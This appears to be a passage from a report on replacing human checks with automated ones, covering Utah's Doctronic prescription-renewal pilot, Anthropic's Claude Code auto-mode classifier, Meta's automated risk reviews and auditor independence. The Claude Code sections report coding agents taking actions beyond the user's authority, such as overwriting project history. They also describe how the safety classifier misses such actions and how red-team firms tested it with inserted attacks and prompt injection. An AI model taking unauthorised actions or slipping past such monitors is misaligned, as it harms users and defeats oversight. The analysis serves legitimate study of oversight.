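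Another useful step would have been to get the laboratory results that the first doctors asked for, since the two groups of doctors couldn't settle by discussion what the tests would have found. If nearly all the results had come back normal, the second doctors were probably right to call the tests unnecessary. If several had shown failing kidneys, the first doctors' objections would have been some of the most valuable decisions in the pilot.

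The state's data sheet disclosed the 91 percent and how the second review worked, but the higher figure is still easy to quote on its own. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable" and correctly described the 97 percent as cases in which at least one of two physicians agreed, but did not mention the 91 percent.

The published results include no second opinions on the escalations. If Doctronic had applied the same rule there, some of the 31 percent that doctors called overly cautious would have been counted as correct, raising the 69 percent. So the company did not inflate every score it could. But the published results make the AI look safe when it renews prescriptions and too cautious when it doesn't, and both impressions favour letting it renew more.

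Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more cases. Suppose it did, and the AI began to renew all 87 of the needlessly escalated requests, along with 19 of the 193 that did need a doctor. The number of recommended renewals to which a doctor would object would rise from 65 to 84, an increase of 29 percent. But someone who watched only the agreement rate would see it fall just from 91 to 90 percent, because the AI would be recommending so many more renewals in total.

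### What 250 patients can show about rare harm

About three months after the launch, the state reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is reassuring about phase one, in which a doctor checks every renewal before the patient gets it, but it is very weak evidence about how safe the AI is on its own, because the doctor is there to stop errors that would cause an incident.

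The disagreements between the AI and the doctors are more informative. Doctronic rated them on a published scale of medical risk and put each one between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If the ratings are fair, the doctors did not stop any recommendation that would have done serious harm. But the company made the ratings itself and rated only the errors its doctors noticed.

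Even if doctors noticed every serious error, 250 patients would be too few. Suppose each patient makes one request and the AI recommends 180 renewals, none of them seriously wrong. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.7 percent. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. With 20,000 requests, the AI would recommend 14,400 renewals, and as many as 240 could be seriously wrong.

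Phase two would lower the upper limit considerably, to about 48 in 14,400, if the AI recommended renewals for the next 1,000 patients at the same rate and still made no serious errors. But doctors would find any errors only after the prescription had gone out, so patients would bear the risk of the test. Some harms would also take weeks to appear, and the company has to report only the bad outcomes it learns of.

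Once phase three begins, the monthly sample is unlikely to pick up errors this rare. Forty-eight serious errors a year would be four a month. A 5 percent sample would miss all four in about four months out of five, and a 10 percent sample in about two months out of three. Samples this size can show whether common mistakes are becoming more frequent, but doctors would need another way to find the dangerous ones, such as checking more of the renewals for riskier drugs.

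### Objections from doctors

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to change the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks, it argued, can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The Board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

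The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. The department denied that the state had any interest in the company's finances and invited the Board to look at the data as they came in.

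The point about review is a fairly good reply to the demand for an immediate suspension, because patients probably face little more risk than in an ordinary clinic as long as a doctor checks each renewal properly. But it is not a reply to the objection to phases two and three, when patients lose that protection.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse. It argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone, and it warned of automation bias.

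State officials have since given the Board further arguments in a presentation titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. They reported that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, that the disagreements generally carried mild risk, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

The comparison between doctors matters because no system could agree with every doctor if doctors disagree among themselves. The comparison is also plausible. In the symmetrical example above, two doctors would reach the same verdict in 88 of 100 cases, while a single doctor would agree with the AI in 91. But the published second reviews covered only disputed cases, in which the second doctor agreed with the first one time in three. To measure how often doctors agree in general, the evaluators would also need second opinions on the approvals. Even if doctors agree with the AI as often as with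 one another, the AI and the doctors may make different kinds of mistakes, some much more dangerous than others.

Some outside opinion was favorable. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, reviewed the contract and called it a "well-designed pilot program with several guardrails", in a commentary quoted by Awesome Capital (2026). Mello worried more that once a system is accepted, its vendor can update it substantially without another full review.

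### Which doctors to compare it with

Critics also objected that the AI is not required to see a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts record lists the drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. In May the Office considered whether to require access to the full record, and its answer depended largely on what it compared the AI with.

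The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that many human prescribers don't see the full record either. Emergency doctors often rely on what the patient tells them, telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and in busy clinics a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. The AI's information looks about normal compared with these cases, but poor compared with what a family doctor has when the patient's blood tests are on the screen.

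The Office conceded that emergency doctors can examine the patient, and that a full record matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. It also acknowledged that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. So neither the Office nor its critics could say how often an ordinary renewal in Utah is wrong. If outside doctors reviewed a random sample of human renewals in the same way as the AI's, both sides would have a much better basis for comparison.

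The Office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, but letting them refuse. A strict requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of adults in Utah by one estimate. People who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine.

The argument was weaker in claiming that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list included three drugs that affect blood clotting and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the same memorandum proposed that patients taking any of these have current laboratory results on file. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The critics had therefore found problems that the pre-launch review had missed or accepted.

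### What each side stands to gain

Doctronic has the clearest interest in less review. Its founders expect an AI consultation that costs a few dollars today to cost pennies within a few years, but the cost of having a doctor check it will not fall as fast. They also hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, and they have spoken to regulators in Arizona. A good result in Utah would help with all of these plans. The company also has some incentive to keep doctors involved, since it sells video visits and might earn money from escalated cases if patients pay for them, and a serious injury would badly hurt its business.

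It was less clear how much of such an injury the company would have to pay for. Its public terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. As in the earlier cost calculations, a company that expects to pay only a small part of the loss will tend to undervalue the doctor who prevents it.

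The Office has no share in the profits, so its denial of a financial motive seems fair, but it does have an institutional interest in the pilot's success. The legislature created the Office to run these agreements, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists fostering innovation among its aims, along with protecting the public. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, reads like a launch announcement. About 40 more proposals were waiting when officials spoke to the Board, and a failure in the first medical pilot would make those harder to approve. Still, the Office published the less flattering 91 percent figure and demanded changes that Doctronic would probably not have chosen.

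Doctors have a stake too, because renewals bring patients back to their clinics and keep a valuable task within the profession. Neither the Board nor the American College of Physicians offered figures on how often doctors renew a drug wrongly. But the College asked for independent evidence before any move to autonomous renewals, and that evidence could equally support Doctronic's case or the doctors'.

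### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. It is unclear whether the pilot has left that phase since. The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October, and the contract allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot on 1 December as running under its agreement, which suggests that the state extended it.

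The independent evaluation appears to have no published results yet. There is also little evidence of benefits. In the spring the Office said it had only anecdotes about benefits such as help in several languages and at any hour, because it had agreed with Doctronic to focus on safety first and measure economic and health effects later.

Utah has expanded the program. In October it approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic. The projects range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new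 clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large local health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Using outside evaluators from the start is clearly better than asking a company's doctors to grade its AI, provided the evaluators can choose the cases and publish their findings.

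On 24 November the Office and a state legislator posted a draft law that sets a stricter standard for review than the Doctronic agreement does. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed professional evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, does not count. Phases two and three would therefore involve no meaningful review, and systems that work this way could operate only inside the sandbox, with full liability for malpractice. Phase one could qualify, but only if the reviewing doctors have enough time and information to judge each case.

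## When the developer runs the study: human approval in AI companies' own tools

Doctronic needed the agreement of Utah's officials to reduce its doctors' role, but a company that changes the human checks in its own software usually decides alone, using evidence it gathered itself. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with its programming tool, Claude Code, and published enough figures for outsiders to redo part of the analysis. Meta started automating most of its product risk reviews in 2025 and has published far less.

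### From permission prompts to an automated check

Claude Code is a *coding agent*, a program in which an AI model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or send confidential code to a stranger. In manual mode, the original default, the program asks the user to approve most edits and commands before it carries them out. A user may answer hundreds of these permission prompts a day.

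In March 2026 Anthropic added an optional auto mode to Claude Code, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off all approval prompts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the mechanism. Claude can read files and edit the project without any check, since users can normally undo such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model instructed to look for actions that destroy data, leak it or go beyond what the user asked for. Its first pass gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the first pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it in more depth and may clear it. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot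 influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on three subscription plans would start in auto mode from the following week. In late October the company extended the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by mid-November, except in a configuration for US health data, where they still started in manual mode. Users can switch back, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

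### One dangerous command each

To support the August change, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

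The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 12 to 16 percent for the testers and 87 to 91 percent for the classifier, so chance cannot explain the gap. The classifier's interval may need to be wider, because Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same command, the classifier's decisions on it were not independent.

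Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked six. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5 percent, with a range of 2 to 11 percent. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to notice too.

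If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, people who click the way the testers did would stop one extra dangerous command in about 1.8 million prompts, which would take them about 2,400 hours. At $50 an hour, that time would cost roughly $120,000.

Letting people overrule the classifier could undo nearly all of its benefit. If the classifier could only raise an alarm, and people answered it as carelessly as the testers answered ordinary prompts, the arrangement would stop only the 137 commands (13.0 percent) that both the classifier and the testers blocked. An alarm that explained the danger would probably get more attention than a routine prompt, but the study did not test one.

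### What the testers leave open

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and depending on how the firm paid them, they may have gained by finishing quickly. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Dangerous commands are also probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, so real users may be less alert. It is hard to tell in which direction these differences bias the result overall.

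A more serious limitation is that users know what they meant better than any classifier can infer it, but the testers could make little use of that knowledge. When Anthropic examined the classifier's mistakes in March, it found that most were cases where the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks Claude to clean up a proposed change and Claude tries to overwrite the project's history, the user can tell at once whether they intended that. The August study probably contained few cases like this, because it replaced real commands with clearly dangerous ones.

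The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. This looks like fatigue, which suggests people would do better with fewer prompts. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the fall. Even early on, the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts would probably not be enough.

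Better prompts might help more. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they evidently engage when they have something meaningful to judge. People often reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch problems. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, and the planted commands are much better evidence of it.

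Anthropic could have tested a version in which the classifier handles routine commands and people see only the few that cannot be undone, each with a plain description of what they might lose. If people in that version caught half of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would be 94.5 percent.

The study's published results also omit how often either side blocked a safe command. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's result, because in a March test on 10,000 real actions it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

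Anthropic can reply that a default should be judged against what people actually do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had made rules that let Claude run almost any command without asking. For these people, auto mode adds a check they did not have. This is a convincing argument for the new default, but a much weaker one for telling a bank's engineers to stop reviewing changes to its live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes of that kind.

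### How often the classifier misses

The March report included a test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 percent, with a range of 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused each action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample includes cases that people caught and the classifier would have let through. The sample cannot show how often people catch such actions, because it leaves out every action that nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". In August the company instead compared the classifier with typical users, and the classifier did far better.

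An independent test in April found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that involved running and deploying software. The user's goal was always clear, but the instructions left open what Claude should change or how much damage it might do. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions in the test were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier does not check. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones.

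Ji and colleagues stress that their workload was unusually ambiguous and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. They also tested an early version and had no human reviewers for comparison. But the file edits show a gap in the August study, which tested only commands. A classifier can catch 89 percent of dangerous commands and still miss the same damage when Claude causes it by editing a file.

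Anthropic also brought in two outside firms. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks the company had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that result includes attacks Anthropic had seen. If the old version had also missed 12 percent of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed about 8 percent of them.

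| Test | Cases | Missed | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went too far, March | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Artificial data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions, not all dangerous | 81% | 74–87% |
| Planted commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Apollo's attacks, August | Number not published | 7% | Cannot be calculated |

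The August rate is lower than the 17 percent from March, but the ranges overlap and the cases are different, so the two figures do not show that the classifier improved.

The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. It ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent. If all ten runs of an attack always have the same result, there are effectively only 72 attempts, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. Even with the checks turned off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop and the result is mainly evidence about the models.

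In its August announcement, Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure we tested". But as Anthropic describes the two outside tests, neither included people approving commands. The published evidence that auto mode is safer than manual review therefore comes from the 1,053 testers and one comparison of real sessions.

### Harm in real sessions

That comparison covers May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Anthropic took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto sessions.

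Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a range of uncertainty for the difference of 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the range would be about 2 to 6 points, and auto mode would be clearly ahead. With only 100 in each, the range would include zero.

A large sample could mislead too, because both percentages depend on which sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the monitoring flagged all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to total 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for instance, the monitoring flagged sessions for containing a blocked command.

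The users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic had advised careful human review for high-stakes systems, so people working on live databases, where mistakes can do more damage, may have kept manual mode. Auto sessions probably ran longer, which would have given them more chances to go wrong and made auto mode look worse than it was. Anthropic could have avoided much of this uncertainty by first changing the default for a random half of its users and comparing serious harm across all their sessions.

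### The company's interest and its disclosures

Anthropic sells access to its models, and customers can use them much more if they do not have to keep stopping for approval. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, a company post about customers who use auto mode, that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" in long or parallel sessions. Anthropic also reported that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Those customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

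The company also disclosed much that did not help its case. It called the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", and in August it published the six commands that only people had caught. Nobody could have built the two-by-two table without them. The company also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses.

Willison (2026), a widely read software blogger, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubted that any automated check could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to install a malicious package. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would help whether a person or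 an automated check approves the commands. No outside group appears to have repeated the study with human testers.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Before Meta releases a new feature, it assesses whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. People used to do almost all of this work, and a feature could not reach billions of users until they approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

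Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project involves new risks or the team asks for a review.

Meta's public evidence for the change consists mostly of general statements. In an October 2025 memo quoted in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had brought "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no error rates for the old or new process. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so it should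 have had plenty of cases to compare.

Current and former employees objected that faster launches with less scrutiny would allow more harm. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta evaluates them on. The reporters wrote that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. This is a strong objection to the questionnaire, because software that relies on a team's answers will miss any risk the team fails to mention.

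The critics also gave no figures for what human reviewers caught. One former employee argued that public scrutiny of Meta's launches "regularly finds issues" that the company should have taken more seriously. That may be a reason not to speed up, but human reviewers had presumably approved many of those launches.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the internal documents showed that it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions but said that the reporting had mischaracterised the plans. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview reported in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published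 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said the software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as when to delete data, and sends anything the rules do not cover to a person. If that is accurate, most of the danger lies in projects that look routine on the questionnaire but are not.

Meta also said it was auditing automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Such audits could find projects with serious missed risks if they sample enough decisions. If Meta automated 27,000 reviews a year and experts re-examined a random 300 without finding a serious missed risk, the true rate could still be 1 percent, or 270 projects a year. Protti's 2026 article does not give the size or results of any audit.

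Meta might also have used Europe as a comparison. According to an internal announcement, its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union. If people there kept reviewing features that software had approved for other countries, Meta could have counted the serious risks they found that the software had missed.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week, which cited the New York Times. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Protti told staff technology could now handle routine processes. With fewer experienced reviewers, Meta will find it harder to run a fair comparison later.

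By March 2026 the system also scanned product proposals and looked for problems while engineers wrote the code, which should make it depend less on the questionnaire. Protti wrote that in most cases AI now makes a first pass and experts double-check it, and that the aim was to make manual processes "the fallback". Protti did not say how many cases the experts examine or how often they change the result.

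Meta has since moved towards automating a different kind of human review, the moderation of users' posts. In 2025 it reported that language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. News reports in June 2026 described a plan that could replace most of Meta's human moderators and save billions of dollars. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the plan as a hazard because the reports described possible rather than actual harm.

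## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and Meta themselves gathered most of the evidence about their human checks. An outside auditor could help, but one who depends on the company for fees or for access to its next system has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from fields other than AI.

### Sponsored studies and independent ones

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, which combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies of drugs and devices were 27 percent more likely than others to report that the treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 37 percent) and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19 to 51 percent). An earlier Cochrane review, summarised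 in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, had also found that industry-funded studies were less likely to report harms, but the 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

The share of funding that comes from industry may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials funded wholly or partly by industry. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials that industry funded alone and 80 percent of those it funded with others. Trials with favourable results are probably cited more, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

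A sponsor effect can arise without anyone distorting the results. If half of independent trials found that their treatment worked, a 27 percent relative increase would mean that about 64 percent of industry trials did. A company could produce that gap honestly by dropping weak drugs early and paying for trials of only the promising ones. It could also produce it by choosing a weak comparator or leaving bad results unpublished. Cochrane found that industry-funded studies did about as well as others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives the treatment. Any distortion therefore probably comes mostly from choices that those measures do not cover.

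Education research has a similar gap. Rebecca Wolf and colleagues reported in 2020 that when developers ran or commissioned studies of their own teaching programs, the average effect was about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 in independent studies. They also found evidence that the gap did not arise simply because the developers' programs were better.

In medical AI, a well-known example is a sepsis warning model sold by Epic, which makes software for hospital records. Epic had reported that the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 76 to 83 percent of the time. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. At the alert threshold they tested, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different patients and definitions of sepsis may explain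 part of the gap, and one example is not enough to determine how large the sponsor effect is across medical AI.

All these comparisons leave some doubt about whether the sponsor or the product made the difference. A better test would change how auditors are hired and paid, then have someone independent repeat their measurements. Researchers did this with factories in India.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

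Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories that could pollute heavily. In the usual system, a factory hires and pays an auditor, who should visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, a firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports.

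In practice, factories could look for an auditor who would give them a favourable report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

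The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 in the usual system.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees |
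| Back-checks | None that auditors expect | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

A *back-check* repeats part of an audit to test the first auditor's accuracy. The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. If each factory had an independent 20 percent chance of a visit, an auditor who invented readings at 15 factories would have had about a 96 percent chance of a back-check at one or more of them. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited some factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare audit reports with independent measurements under both sets of rules.

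### What the back-checks found

In the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 percent of their readings as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range. This suggests that many auditors chose a number that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

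Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at those that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

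About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those in the usual system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the usual system, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

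The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once. Making audits more honest might have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

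### Which change mattered

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have caused most of the improvement, or auditors might have improved mainly because someone could catch them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately.

The evidence about individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution under these rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second year, and there was no similar rise under the usual system, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories in the usual system, perhaps because they realised that colleges might back-check those factories too. Higher pay probably didn't improve reporting just by giving audit firms more resources,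 since the same firms reported differently depending on the rules.

The parts also seem to depend on each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Back-checks might do little if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and a randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them. An institution that copied only the cheapest part would probably not see false reports fall by 80 percent.

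The Gujarat audit design best suits assessments of human review when many people can repeat the judgement. Thousands of caseworkers or doctors could regrade a sample of benefit decisions or prescription renewals, so an agency could assign graders at random and pay them from a common fund. CMS's audits of its WISeR contractors resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but the audit score changes a contractor's pay by at most 10 percent, whereas the most accurate auditors in Gujarat earned 50 percent more than the least accurate.

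A back-check also needs a reliable reference standard. Engineers can measure a chimney twice with the same equipment, but a doctor checking another doctor's judgment about a drug may share the same mistaken belief.

### Four levels of AI audit

Auditing a leading AI company is harder because few outsiders have the expertise and the company controls nearly all the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine companies as a whole as well as individual models, and state how much confidence each audit deserves. They describe four levels:

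| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; tests of one system and some private documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; several systems, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
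| 3, high | Several years; all models and any decision or process | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; computing hardware and surprise inspections as well | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level could be achieved straight away. They recommended it for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems less than a year behind the best) and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

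How well an auditor could check a claim such as Meta's that automation improved its risk reviews depends heavily on the level. At level one, the auditor would have to take much of the claim on trust. At level two, the auditor could rerun some of the company's evaluations, compare its written rules with actual decisions, and interview the people who made those decisions. These checks should reveal whether the company picked a favourable result from several, but might miss a problem in a department the auditor never visited.

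### How an auditor can depend on the company

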